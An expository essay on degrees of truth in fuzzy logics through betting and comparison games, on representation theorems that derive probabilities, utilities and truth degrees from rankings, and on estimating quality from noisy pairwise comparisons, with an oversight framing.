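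The two sets of degrees rank A, B and C in the same order, but the opponent's best move now differs between them. Suppose the proponent asserts (A & B) → C. With the higher degrees, the opponent attacks, because his risks on A and B total 0.3 and the proponent's risk on C is 0.5, so she expects to lose €0.20. With the lower degrees, his risks would total 0.9 and hers would be 0.6, so he does not attack.

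Roschger gives an example in which the proponent would lose every comparison of atoms and still win the game. She asserts a → (b → c), where a and b have degree 0.3 and c has degree 0.1. The opponent can make her assert c only by asserting both a and b himself. Since c is less true than either, she would expect to lose money if he asserted only one of them. When he asserts both, she expects to pay €0.90 and receive €1.40. The opponent therefore does better not to challenge her, and the formula is fully true. By contrast, (a ∧ b) → c, which is equivalent in classical logic, has degree 0.8 because the opponent has to assert only one of a and b.

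The game determines the degree of every formula, whereas one play of the truth comparison game tests only one comparison. If a formula has degree 0.7 in Łukasiewicz logic, the proponent can limit her expected loss to €0.30, and the opponent can prevent her from reducing it further.

Although the atoms' risks are probabilities, the degrees of compound formulas need not be. Suppose the experiment for p succeeds 80 percent of the time. "p or not p" is certain if both halves refer to the same trial. But in Giles's game, the proponent has to choose one half to defend. Her best choice is p, which has a risk of 0.2, so the formula has degree 0.8. Fermüller explains that the game treats "p or not p" as the claim that one trial succeeds or a separate trial fails.

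A judge who settles these bets only needs to say whether each experiment succeeded and count the payments. But estimating an expected payment takes many trials. Roschger calculates that, if the trials are independent, an atom with risk r contributes r − r² to the variance of the net payment. Suppose the proponent has asserted an atom with degree 0.5 and the opponent one with degree 0.6. The proponent loses €0.10 per play on average, but the standard deviation of a single play is €0.70. Even after 100 plays, the average has a standard error of €0.07. The players also need to know the risks in advance to choose well, just as they need to know the order of the atoms in the truth comparison game.

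Proving that a formula is always fully true requires a strategy that works for all risks. Freiman traces the method of blind play with backup copies to research on Giles's game. Fermüller and Metcalfe combine the proponent's strategies for all possible risks into one strategy and show that it corresponds to a proof. Each branch of the proof ends in a list of final positions, and for every assignment of risks the proponent must win at least one position on the list. Checking this involves only the order of the atoms in Gödel logic, but it involves sums of risks in Łukasiewicz logic. Roschger notes that linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can do the Łukasiewicz check efficiently.

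### Adapting the bets to the other logics

Changing how players settle their bets gives the "and" of the other two logics. Suppose a player asserts A and B, whose experiments have probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 of succeeding. In Giles's game, she pays €1 for each experiment that fails, so she expects to lose €0.30. For product logic, she pays €1 in total unless both experiments succeed. If they are independent, she expects to lose 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = €0.28. For Gödel logic, the other player chooses one assertion to test, and she pays €1 if it fails. He chooses B, which is riskier, so she expects to lose €0.20. Subtracting these expected losses from 1 gives 0.7, 0.72 and 0.8, the degrees of "A and B" in the three logics.

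The new ways of settling bets require a repair to the rule for "if–then". Roschger considers the claim ¬p → q, where p is wholly false and q is less than fully true. In both Gödel and product logic, ¬p is fully true, so the claim is only as true as q and the proponent should lose. But if the opponent attacks by asserting ¬p, the proponent asserts q and then attacks ¬p by asserting p, which makes the opponent assert ⊥. Both players are now certain to owe €1, the opponent for ⊥ and the proponent for p, which always fails. Under the new ways of settling bets, q adds nothing to the proponent's debt, so the players come out even and she wins. In Giles's original game, she would also have to pay for q, and the opponent would come out ahead.

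To prevent this, Roschger uses a rule from Fermüller's work. When the proponent attacks the opponent's "if A then B" by asserting A, the opponent may abandon the current game and start a new one. In the new game she asserts only A, he asserts only B, and she must expect a strict gain to win. In the example, she would assert p and he would assert ⊥. Both are certain to lose €1, so she makes no gain and loses the game. The proponent has a similar option when the opponent attacks one of her conditionals, but she only has to expect to break even to win the new game.

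The new game tests whether B is strictly less true than A, so the repair brings back the kind of direct comparison that the truth comparison game uses throughout. It also gives the two players different rules. Another version forbids players to attack a conditional whose "if" part is no truer than its "then" part, but they must then work out who would win that side game before they move.

Even after the repair, the proponent's winning strategies show only whether a formula is fully true, and her expected loss no longer gives its degree. Fermüller calls this a "high(?) price". He also reports that Gödel and product logic provably have no game of Giles's type that captures the degrees. *From Games to Truth Functions* (2014) identifies conditions on payoffs under which a graded logic can be derived from such a game. These logics include Łukasiewicz logic and Abelian logic, which allows any real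 number as a degree.

One of Fermüller's conditions is that two positions with equal payoffs must still have equal payoffs after the same assertions are added to both. Suppose that in one position each player has asserted an atom of degree 0.5, and in another each has asserted an atom of degree 0.9. Both positions are even. If the proponent then asserts an atom of degree 0.7, it costs her another €0.30 in either position under Giles's bets. If the opponent instead picks one assertion to test, the extra atom costs her nothing in the first position, because he still picks the one at 0.5, but it costs her €0.20 in the second. With the product bet, it costs her €0.15 in the first and €0.27 in the second. Only under Giles's bets does the cost of an assertion not depend on the other assertions.

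### Playing without naming degrees

Some other games for graded logics require the players to mention degrees, for example by claiming that a formula is true to at least degree 0.7. *Semantic Games with Backtracking for T-norm Based Fuzzy Logics* (Fermüller) avoids this by having the players keep a stack of formulas. They analyse one formula until they reach an atom, and the stack then determines how the game continues. If a conjunction requires them to examine both parts, for example, they can put one part on the stack and return to it later. The players also always work on a single formula, whereas in Giles's game several compound assertions may be waiting and the rules don't specify which comes first.

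Fermüller gives backtracking games for all three logics and proves that they match the intended degrees. In Łukasiewicz and product logic, though, whoever determines the payoffs still needs the atoms' numerical degrees as well as their order, even if the players never state a number. With the order alone, a backtracking game would give the same result for both sets of degrees in the earlier table, and one of those results would be wrong.

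### Fixed points in a logic of comparison

Gödel logic can gain some numerical content without changes to its "and" and "if–then", for example by adding constants, which are statements whose degrees never change. Suppose the constant ½ has degree 0.5. The players can then test whether B is more than half true by comparing it with ½. B passes this test at degree 0.8 but not at 0.5, so the comparison distinguishes the two sets of degrees that plain Gödel logic treats alike. Stretching the scale is now harmless only if it leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 in place.

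More constants narrow the degrees further. With a constant at every tenth, a judge might find that A lies between 0.8 and 0.9, B between 0.7 and 0.8, and C between 0.5 and 0.6. The Łukasiewicz conjunction of A and B then lies between 0.5 and 0.7, which doesn't settle whether it is truer than C. If the judge uses constants at every twentieth and finds that A is above 0.85, B above 0.75 and C below 0.55, the conjunction is above 0.6 and so truer than C. But someone has to do this sum outside the logic, because no formula of Gödel logic with constants can add two degrees. A formula's degree there is always 0, 1 or the degree of one of its atoms or constants.

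The other addition is a negation ~p with degree 1 − p. Unlike Gödel logic's own negation, ~p becomes steadily less true as p becomes truer. Because p is truer than ~p exactly when its degree is above 0.5, comparing the two fixes the point at which a statement is as true as it is false, without using a constant.

Comparing p with the negation of a different statement q involves a limited kind of addition, because p ≤ ~q ("p is no truer than q is false") holds exactly when the degrees of p and q add up to at most 1. In the earlier table, C is truer than ~B for the higher degrees (0.5 against 0.2) but less true for the lower ones (0.4 against 0.5), so this negation also distinguishes the two sets.

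The truth comparison game extends to both additions. For example, a player can defend ~F ≤ ~G by defending G ≤ F. Plays now end in comparisons among atoms, negated atoms and constants, and winning strategies for blind play still correspond to proofs. The judge must be able to compare how true one statement is with how false another is, or compare a statement with a known standard, but never has to add or subtract.

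These comparisons still don't provide enough information for Łukasiewicz and product logic. Suppose A, B and C change from 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The order of the three atoms, their negations and the constant ½ stays the same, so Gödel logic with both additions gives the same verdicts before and after. But the Łukasiewicz conjunction of A and B falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the product conjunction falls from 0.72 to 0.42, so both conjunctions go from being truer than C to being less true than C. Adding a constant at 0.75 would reveal that A and B had changed. With a constant for every fraction between 0 and 1, comparisons would determine each atom's degree exactly. The judge would then need a supply of statements whose degrees are already known, much as lotteries with stated odds provide known probabilities.

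## When an order over claims fixes numbers

Lotteries with stated odds give an overseer a ready-made scale, but some rankings fix numbers without one. A representation theorem lists properties of a ranking that guarantee that some assignment of numbers agrees with it. A uniqueness theorem identifies the other assignments that also agree. If all the assignments differ only in their unit and their zero, the ranking determines an interval scale in Stevens's sense.

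Marrano (2016), in *Truth from Comparison*, distinguishes two kinds of agreement between an order over claims and the numbers assigned to them. In weak agreement, a claim that ranks no higher than another never gets a higher number, but two claims of different rank may get the same one. Strong agreement also requires that the higher-ranked of two claims always get the higher number.

### De Finetti's axioms and a counterexample

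In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti tried to base probability on judgements of the form "A is at least as likely as B". His axioms amount to the following:

- The overseer can compare any two claims.
- The comparisons are transitive.
- No claim is less likely than a contradiction, and a certain truth is more likely than a contradiction.
- If C is incompatible with both A and B, then A is at least as likely as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or C".

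Every ranking by probability satisfies these axioms. The fourth holds because replacing A with "A or C" and B with "B or C" raises both probabilities by the probability of C. Snow (2005) reports in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement* that de Finetti conjectured the converse in 1949, that for finitely many possibilities, any ranking that satisfies the axioms agrees with some probability.

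Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted the conjecture in 1959. Suppose exactly one of five answers, a to e, is right, and an overseer ranks all 32 claims that the right answer is in some particular group. The ranking includes these comparisons:

| More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|
| d | a or c |
| b or c | a or d |
| a or e | c or d |
| a, c or d | b or e |

If the answers had probabilities, each row would be an inequality between sums of those probabilities. The left and right columns both add up to 2a + b + 2c + 2d + e, where each letter stands for that answer's probability, so this total would have to be greater than itself.

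The axioms don't rule this out. If the answers a to e have weights 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10, the rows of the table are all ties, at 6, 7, 11 and 12 respectively. The only other ties come from adding the same answers to both sides of one of these. In every tie exactly one side includes d, so three claims never tie with one another, and transitivity can't link one tie to the next. The overseer may therefore break each of the four ties in either direction, as long as they break the ties derived from it the same way. Breaking all four in favour of the left column satisfies every axiom, but no probability fits the resulting order.

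### Scott's condition

Dana Scott gave a simpler version of the condition that Kraft and colleagues had found missing from de Finetti's axioms. It applies to any list of the overseer's comparisons, with repeats allowed, where the claim judged at least as likely is on the left of each comparison. If every possibility appears in the claims on the left as often as in those on the right, none of the comparisons may be strict. Together with de Finetti's axioms, this condition is necessary and sufficient for a finite ranking to agree with a probability.

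Snow explains the condition by having the overseer choose between two tickets for each row of the table, where a ticket pays $1 if its claim is true. The overseer takes the four tickets on the left and expects them to pay more in total than the four on the right. But the left set cannot pay more, because both sets pay $2 if the right answer is a, c or d, and $1 if it is b or e.

Checking a ranking against Scott's condition can be a lot of work, because the lists can be any length. In *The Logic of Qualitative Probability*, Delgrande, Renne and Sack (2019) point out that earlier logics needed infinitely many axiom schemas to express the condition, and that these schemas grow exponentially. Their logic instead lets the overseer compare whole lists of claims by their combined probability, so a finite set of schemas is enough. In the example, an overseer who compares lists this way would have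 to treat the two lists of four claims as equal.

Snow's own repair is to compare leads, meaning how much more likely one claim is than another. Suppose A and B are incompatible, and so are C and D. Then "A or B" is at least as likely as "C or D" exactly when A's lead over C is at least as large as D's lead over B. Under this rule, the rows of the table imply that each of these leads is larger than the next: a over a contradiction, "c or d" over e, b over a, d over c, and a over a contradiction again. The rows are therefore inconsistent, because a's lead over a contradiction would have to be larger than itself. The overseer still only makes comparisons, but now has to rank differences as well as claims.

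The overseer's instructions also matter. Someone asked to rank claims by "credibility" might judge each group of answers by its most credible member. If a is the most credible answer, "a or b" ties with "a or c" even when b is more credible than c, which violates de Finetti's fourth axiom. Snow shows that this ordering can carry the same information as one based on probabilities, so he doesn't regard it as irrational. He recommends a more specific task, in which the overseer picks one claim from each pair so that as many picks as possible turn out true.

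### When only one probability fits

A ranking that agrees with one assignment of probabilities usually agrees with many. With three possible answers, the probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 put all the groups of answers in the same order as 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. If an overseer supplies only that order, it doesn't determine whether the first answer has a probability of 0.40 or 0.45.

De Finetti removed this freedom by assuming that, for any number n, the overseer can divide all the possibilities into n equally likely events. Each event must then have probability 1/n. If a claim is at least as likely as k of these events together but less likely than k + 1 of them, its probability lies between k/n and (k + 1)/n. As n increases, this range narrows towards a single number.

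Leonard Savage used a slightly weaker condition. As Marrano presents it, for every n, the possibilities can be divided into n events such that no r of them together are more likely than any r + 1 of them. The events need not be equally likely, but none can be much more likely than the rest. With this condition and the axioms, exactly one probability measure weakly agrees with the ranking. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence of a Unique Measure Strictly Agreeing* notes that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if there are only three possibilities and they tie, each must have probability one third, even though the condition fails.

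A ranking of infinitely many events by likelihood may still not fix their probabilities. Wakker's *Misunderstandings about Savage (1954)* gives an example, which we can picture as a machine that prints a number between 0 and 1. With probability 2/3 it prints exactly one half, and otherwise it picks a number uniformly from the range. An interval that contains one half is more likely than one that doesn't, and within each group the longer interval is more likely. Raising the 2/3 to 3/4 leaves this ranking unchanged. Dividing the range into smaller parts can't split the large probability at one half, so comparing events doesn't reveal its exact size.

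### Measuring a claim against known chances

Coin tosses can supply the equally likely events. Four tosses of a fair coin have 16 possible sequences, so an event that covers 11 of them has a chance of 11/16, or 0.6875. Suppose an overseer believes a claim to degree 0.7 but has never put a number on it. The overseer can narrow down the claim's probability by comparing the claim with four such events.

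| Sequences covered | Chance | Overseer's judgement of the claim | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | more likely | 0.5 to 1 |
| 12 | 0.75 | less likely | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.625 | more likely | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 11 | 0.6875 | more likely | 0.6875 to 0.75 |

Each comparison halves the range, so ten comparisons would leave a range narrower than 0.001. The overseer only has to say, for example, whether they would rather win $10 if the claim is true or if one of the 11 sequences comes up, because the numbers come from the reference events. But one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half, so an overseer who makes random errors would have to repeat comparisons.

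Snow doubts that de Finetti would have welcomed the coin. De Finetti held that all probability is personal, and he was vague about where his equally likely events came from. An overseer who distrusts the coin can't use it to measure the probability of claims.

The method also measures only what the overseer believes. An overseer can satisfy every axiom and still judge a false claim more likely than an event covering 15 of the 16 sequences. The theorem then assigns that claim a probability above 0.93.

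### A claim and its own negation

If the overseer only wants to know whether a claim is more likely true than false, they can compare it with its negation instead of a coin. The probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1, so the claim is more likely than its negation exactly when its probability is above 0.5.

Ranking claims together with their negations supplies some of the information that a plain ranking leaves out. If the second scoring in the earlier table (0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1) is read as probabilities, the overseer ranks "not A" above A and each of the other negations above its claim. The ranking of all eight statements therefore shows that each claim has a probability below 0.5, which a ranking of the four claims alone could not show.

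To judge whether an answer is more likely right than wrong, the overseer has to compare it with the claim that one of its rivals is right, not with each rival separately. If three answers have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the first is more likely than either of the others but still has a 0.60 chance of being wrong.

Comparing a claim with its negation provides only one threshold, a probability of 0.5. Claims believed with probability 0.51 and 0.99 both pass it, so an overseer who wants to accept only claims above 0.9 needs another reference event.

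### Utility from choices between lotteries

Economists had a similar debate about value. Marrano quotes Vilfredo Pareto, who argued in 1906 that economic theory needs to know only whether one pleasure is larger than another. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that choices between lotteries can determine more than an order. Their theorem assumes that a person can rank all lotteries transitively and that two further conditions hold:

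- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a given chance of A, and otherwise C, is better than the same chance of B, and otherwise C.

Suppose a medical assistant can give a correct answer, a vague but harmless one, or a dangerous one. We can assign the correct answer a utility of 1 and the dangerous one a utility of 0. The overseer compares the vague answer with lotteries that yield the correct answer with some probability and the dangerous one otherwise. If the overseer is indifferent when that probability is 0.8, the vague answer has a utility of 0.8. Going from dangerous to vague is then worth four times as much as going from vague to correct.

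The vague answer's utility of 0.8 must also hold in every other lottery. In a lottery with an even chance of the vague answer or the dangerous one, independence lets the overseer replace the vague answer with its equivalent, an 80 percent chance of the correct one. The lottery is then as good as a 40 percent chance of the correct answer, which matches the average of the two answers' utilities, 0.8 and 0. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome, so ranking lotteries means ranking their average utilities.

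Squaring the utilities would preserve the order of the three answers but lower the vague one to 0.64. The vague answer would then rank below a 70 percent chance of the correct answer, although the overseer prefers it to that lottery. Only changes of the form ax + b, where a is positive, preserve the ranking of all lotteries by average utility, so utility is measured on an interval scale.

The overseer makes only ordinal judgements, but the lotteries contain numerical probabilities. Frank Ramsey's earlier strategy, which *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* follows, begins without stated odds. The first step is to find an event that the person considers as likely as not. If someone prefers one prize to another but doesn't care which they get if the event happens and which if it doesn't, they give the event a probability of one half. Suppose that person is also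 indifferent between "A if the event happens, otherwise D" and "B if it happens, otherwise C". Then A and D have the same total utility as B and C, so the gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D. Once such choices have fixed the utilities, bets on other events reveal the probabilities the person gives them. The paper's 1950s model uses finitely many outcomes, equally spaced in utility, and requires no choices between a gamble and a sure thing.

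These methods recover the trade-offs a person would accept. In the medical example, 0.8 measures how good the vague answer is compared with the other two, not how likely it is to be true.

### "Truer than" as the basic notion

Marrano applies the same approach to degrees of truth. She starts with the relation "no truer than" between sentences and derives numbers from it, instead of assuming that each sentence already has a degree. She calls the relation a pairwise valuation. It must be transitive, every sentence must be no truer than itself, and sentences that are equally true must be interchangeable inside compound sentences. For example, if A is as true as A′, then "not A" must be as true as "not A′".

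To connect the ranking to a particular logic, she requires that everything provable in the logic rank as fully true, and that "if A then B" be fully true exactly when A is no truer than B. If contradictions also rank strictly below logical truths, at least one assignment of degrees between 0 and 1 obeys the rules of Łukasiewicz logic and weakly agrees with the ranking. If the overseer can also compare every pair of sentences, exactly one assignment does. Strong agreement requires a further condition, which rules out sentences that are infinitely less true than others.

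In Gödel logic, by contrast, one can stretch the degrees without changing the ranking. Łukasiewicz logic fixes them because the overseer also has to rank compound sentences, which provide thresholds like the earlier ones for ¬p. For example, if p has degree 0.7, "p & p" is truer than "not p", so p must be above two thirds, and "p & p & p" is less true than "not p", so p must be below three quarters.

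The result depends on choosing the logic first, and Marrano acknowledges that her approach doesn't remove that choice. Few overseers will have a firm view on whether "p & p & p" is truer than "not p" unless they calculate.

One ranking cannot represent both truth and probability. If heads and tails rank equally for a fair coin, a pairwise valuation must rank "heads or tails" equal to "heads or heads". A ranking by probability must put "heads or tails" higher, because it is certain. This is why de Finetti restricted his fourth axiom to incompatible claims, while Marrano's corresponding condition has no such restriction.

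### Can any two statements be compared?

The philosopher Rosanna Keefe, whose objections Marrano discusses, denies that there is always a fact about which of two borderline statements is truer. Intelligence has several dimensions, so it is hard to say whether "Einstein is intelligent" is truer than "Mozart is intelligent". Statements about unrelated subjects are even harder to compare, but a theory that puts every statement on one scale has to rank them.

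Marrano replies by letting the ranking leave some pairs undecided. Several assignments of degrees then fit the ranking, each completing it differently. She thinks this loss of uniqueness is acceptable. Brian Weatherson also takes "truer" as basic and rejects the assumption that all sentences are comparable, but unlike Marrano, he does not require that numbers can represent the ranking.

Weatherson also objects that someone may accept that A is less true than B without accepting that "if A then B" is fully true, especially when A and B are unrelated. Marrano answers that classical logic has the same oddity, since it counts "if A then B" as true whenever A is false. She adds that the ranking can leave unrelated sentences incomparable.

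### Are the numbers real?

Keefe also asks what could settle that a coat is red to degree 0.322 and not 0.321. Nicholas Smith, who defends degrees of truth, answers doubts about what degrees are by arguing that only their structure matters. He points out that truth values in classical logic are no less mysterious. Marrano finds this answer incomplete, because the real numbers have a rich structure and somebody has to decide which parts of it describe truth. Like Fermüller, she treats the numbers as a convenience. On her account, only the order describes something in how people talk and think.

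That answer works best for Gödel logic, where many sets of numbers fit one order. It is weaker for Łukasiewicz logic when all sentences are comparable, because the comparisons then determine every decimal place. Anyone who finds 0.322 too precise must also find some of those comparisons too precise. Leaving some pairs undecided would meet both of Keefe's objections.

She also objects that a degree of truth for "he is tall" merely measures height again. Marrano replies that Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, at 2.18 metres, is taller than Michael Jordan, at 1.98, but it seems fully true of both that they are tall. The order of heights therefore differs from the order of truth. The order of truth can also relate statements about different properties, which no scale of height can do.

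Timothy Williamson and Keefe raise the problem of higher-order vagueness against theories that assign exact degrees of truth. Such a theory replaces one sharp line between tall and not tall with many, and Williamson argues that applying the theory again to its own statements doesn't help. Marrano's ranking doesn't assign each statement an exact degree, but she concedes that it still draws a sharp line between fully true and borderline statements.

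Numerical degrees of truth do seem to explain why each step in the heap paradox is so convincing, which a ranking cannot fully explain. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap being a heap, yet repeating the step eventually leaves no heap. On the usual account in Łukasiewicz logic, each step has the form "if this is a heap, so is the pile with one grain fewer", and some steps are true only to a degree such as 0.99, so people accept them because they are nearly true. A ranking can show that a step is less than fully true, but not that it is nearly true. Marrano offers a partial substitute, which is that the conditional for removing one grain is at least as true as the conditional for removing several at once from the same pile. This explains why small steps are more plausible than large ones, but not why they seem almost certain.

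### What an overseer must be able to compare

The theorems require comparisons well beyond a ranking of the claims at issue. The overseer must compare each claim with events such as coin tosses to fix a probability, and choose between gambles to fix a utility. To fix a degree of truth in Łukasiewicz logic, the overseer must rank compound sentences in line with that logic's rules. Comparing a claim with its negation takes the least extra work, but it shows only whether the claim is more likely true than false.

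Without outside reference events, a complete ranking requires many comparisons. Ten possible answers form 1,024 groups, which give more than 500,000 pairs to compare, and even a consistent ranking of all the groups may not determine the probabilities. With coin tosses as reference events, four comparisons place the probability of any single claim within a range of 0.0625.

An overseer who can't make some of these comparisons can still narrow a claim's probability to a range. Suppose they judge the claim more likely than a chance of 0.5 and less likely than a chance of 0.75, but can't decide about 0.625. Every probability between 0.5 and 0.75 then fits their judgements. They can accept the claim as more likely true than false and reject it if the threshold is 0.8, but they can't decide if the threshold is 0.7.

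## Recovering strength from noisy comparisons

A single error by the overseer can ruin the coin-toss method, but errors can also show how far apart two answers are in quality, provided the overseer errs more often when the answers are close. An overseer who never errs picks the better answer every time, whether the gap is slight or huge, so repeating the comparison reveals nothing about the gap's size.

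### From win rates to distances

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of such errors. Items A and B have fixed qualities a and b, but each time the overseer compares them, they perceive the gap a − b with random noise. They pick A if the noisy gap is positive. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so A wins with probability Φ((a − b)/σ), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. When a − b equals σ, A wins about 84 percent of the time.

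The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, starts with ratios instead. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. If we write the strengths as eᵃ and eᵇ and divide through by eᵃ, the chance that A wins becomes

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

The gap between the scores a and b is then the logarithm of A's odds of winning.

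| Gap in score | Odds of winning | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 to 1 | 99.995% |

Adding gaps in strength is equivalent to multiplying the odds of winning. If A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C equally often, the model predicts that A beats C 88 percent of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

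*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) treats the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models as members of one family, in which the win rate depends on the gap in strength divided by the noise. The two models differ mostly when win rates are close to 0 or 1. If A beats B 95 percent of the time and B beats C equally often, C should beat A about once in 360 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and about once in 2,000 under Thurstone.

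The size of a gap in strength is hard to estimate when the win rate is near 100 percent. If A wins 73 of 100 comparisons, the best Bradley–Terry estimate of the gap is 0.99, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 1.44. If A wins all 100, there is no finite best estimate. A gap of 6 would produce that result 78 percent of the time, and a gap of 20 almost always would. Shah and colleagues show that the worst-case error in the scores is unlimited unless one assumes in advance that the scores lie within some bound.

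The gap between two answers is also measured in units of the overseer's noise. Suppose one overseer prefers answer A to answer B 73 percent of the time, and a more careful one, with half the noise, prefers A 88 percent of the time. Anyone who assumes that both overseers are equally noisy will conclude that the gap is twice as large for the careful one, even though both compared the same two answers.

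### The missing zero point

Both models use only the gaps between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no win rate. Suppose a claim's score is the log odds that it is true, so a score of 0 means an even chance. The scores in the following two batches of claims differ by a constant of 5.

| Claim | Score in batch 1 | Chance of truth | Score in batch 2 | Chance of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
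| A | 4 | 98% | −1 | 27% |
| B | 3 | 95% | −2 | 12% |
| C | 2 | 88% | −3 | 5% |
| D | 1 | 73% | −4 | 2% |

In both batches, claim A beats claim B 73 percent of the time and claim C 88 percent of the time. Every claim in batch 1 may be true and every claim in batch 2 false, but no number of comparisons within each batch would reveal this difference.

The constant can also vary between prompts when labelers only compare responses to the same prompt. A reward model may then rank the responses to each prompt perfectly and still give a false answer to a hard question a higher reward than a true answer to an easy one.

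An overseer can supply the missing zero point by judging some claims directly. These verdicts are called labels. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that even with a perfect ranking, a learner still needs enough labels to find one cut-off on a line.

### Ten labels for a thousand claims

Finding one cut-off takes few labels. Suppose an overseer has ranked 1,000 claims from most to least likely to be true, and every true claim ranks above every false one. If the first 620 are true, a binary search starts by labelling claim 500, which is true, so the cut-off lies below it. Claim 750 is false, so the cut-off lies between the two. Each further label roughly halves the remaining range, and the tenth label locates the cut-off. Ten labels are enough wherever the cut-off falls, because there are 1,001 possible positions, including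 the two in which all the claims are true or all are false, and ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 cases.

*Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that labels the top and bottom claims first. If the two labels agree, all the claims in between must have the same label, so two labels are enough for a batch that is wholly true or wholly false. Otherwise the search needs at most about ten more labels.

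The ranking takes more work. Sorting 1,000 claims requires more than 8,500 comparisons, so this approach saves effort only if comparing is much easier than labelling. Xu and colleagues give the example of medicine, where assessing one patient precisely may require an invasive test, but a doctor can often tell which of two patients is healthier.

Recovering strength also requires labels that are correct or whose error rates are known. Suppose a model judge passes 60 percent of one system's answers and 50 percent of another's. If the judge passes every correct answer and 40 percent of the wrong ones, the systems are right 33 and 17 percent of the time. If it passes 65 percent of the correct answers and no wrong ones, they are right 92 and 77 percent of the time. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove that pass-or-fail verdicts can establish which system is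 better, but generally not how good either one is, assuming the judge has the same error rates for every system and fails wrong answers more often than correct ones. With three or more grades, even the ranking may remain unknown, because it can depend on whether the judge tends to give middle grades to good answers or bad ones.

### Avoiding a full ranking

An overseer can skip many comparisons if the items have features that predict their labels. Kane and colleagues represent each item as a point in space and assume that a flat boundary separates the positive points from the negative ones. The learner can query a point's label or which of two points is further towards the positive side.

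On a plane, a learner that can only ask for labels may have to ask about nearly every point. If it can also ask for comparisons, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. In each round, the learner asks for the labels of 30 random points and uses comparisons to find the positive one closest to the boundary, q. Two edges of the outline around the sampled positive points meet at q. Moving from q along either edge leads to a point at least as far from the boundary, so moving in any direction between the two edges can't cross the boundary. The learner can therefore mark every point in that wedge as positive without asking about it, and it does the same on the negative side. Each round takes at most 60 queries and has at least an even chance of classifying half of the remaining points.

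This doesn't extend to three dimensions, where Kane and colleagues construct sets of n points for which the total number of queries must grow in proportion to n. A learner can still sort the points and find the boundary with a few labels, but can no longer avoid most of the comparisons.

Some points have labels that can't be inferred from the others. Kane and colleagues define the inference dimension as the smallest number k such that any k points include at least one whose label can be inferred from the answers about the others. It is 3 for points on a line and 5 on a plane, but infinite in three dimensions. When it is finite, the number of queries needed to label n points grows roughly as k log k times log n.

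With comparisons, the number of queries again grows slowly with n if the coordinates are short numbers or no point lies too close to the boundary. For example, there are about a million lists of twenty zeros and ones. A learner who can only ask for labels may have to ask for the label of every list, but one who can also ask for comparisons needs 20² = 400 queries, up to constant and logarithmic factors. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) shows that the bad arrangements are also very unlikely if the points come from a reasonably well-behaved distribution.

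These savings may not help much with text. Kane and colleagues' bound on the number of queries for points that lie away from the boundary also grows with the number of dimensions, and language models typically represent a text in thousands of dimensions. For 1,000 claims, that bound exceeds the number of queries needed to label every claim.

Kane and colleagues also assume that every answer is correct, whereas Xu and colleagues allow errors, including comparisons that form a cycle. Their algorithm sorts the items using the noisy comparisons and divides the list into groups. It then runs a binary search over the groups, labelling a few random members of each group it visits and taking the majority label. If the labels are rarely wrong, the number needed doesn't depend, up to logarithmic factors, on how many items there are or how complex the rule is.

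However, the comparisons must be much more accurate than the resulting classification. Suppose that, around the boundary between true and false, a block of false claims ranks above a block of true ones, and each block contains a tenth of all the claims. A random pair has only a 2 percent chance of containing one claim from each block, so nearly all comparisons are right. But any cut-off misclassifies at least 10 percent of the claims. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the labels are used only to place the cut-off, a comparison error rate of ν can result in a classification error rate of √ν. A comparison error rate of 1 percent can therefore leave 10 percent of the claims misclassified, and reducing that to 1 percent would require a comparison error rate of 0.01 percent.

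### When comparisons estimate better than scores

In their 2014 paper, Shah and colleagues analysed how accurately scores and comparisons recover the same hidden qualities. They modelled each score as the item's quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σc, and used Thurstone's model for comparisons, with noise σo. They measured accuracy by the minimax error, the average squared error of the best possible estimation method under the least favourable qualities.

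With n scores spread evenly over d items, the minimax error per item is dσc²/n. For example, if 20 items receive 2,000 scores and each score has a noise of 10 points, each item has 100 scores and an estimate that is typically off by 1 point. For n comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the error per item lies between

0.0008κ × dσo²/n and (5/κ²) × dσo²/n.

Here κ = Φ(2B/σo) × (1 − Φ(2B/σo)), and B is the assumed bound on the qualities.

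Both errors depend on d/n in the same way, so collecting more judgements or adding more items doesn't change which method is better. Comparisons give the smaller error if the noise in each one is low enough relative to the noise in each score. In Shah and colleagues' crowd experiments, comparisons were usually less noisy than scores.

The bounds are too far apart to show where the switch happens. Since κ can't exceed 1/4, the theorem guarantees that comparisons do better only if σo is less than about a ninth of σc. If B equals σo, σo must be less than about a hundredth of σc. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest collecting a few judgements of each kind on items whose true values are known, and estimating the noise from those.

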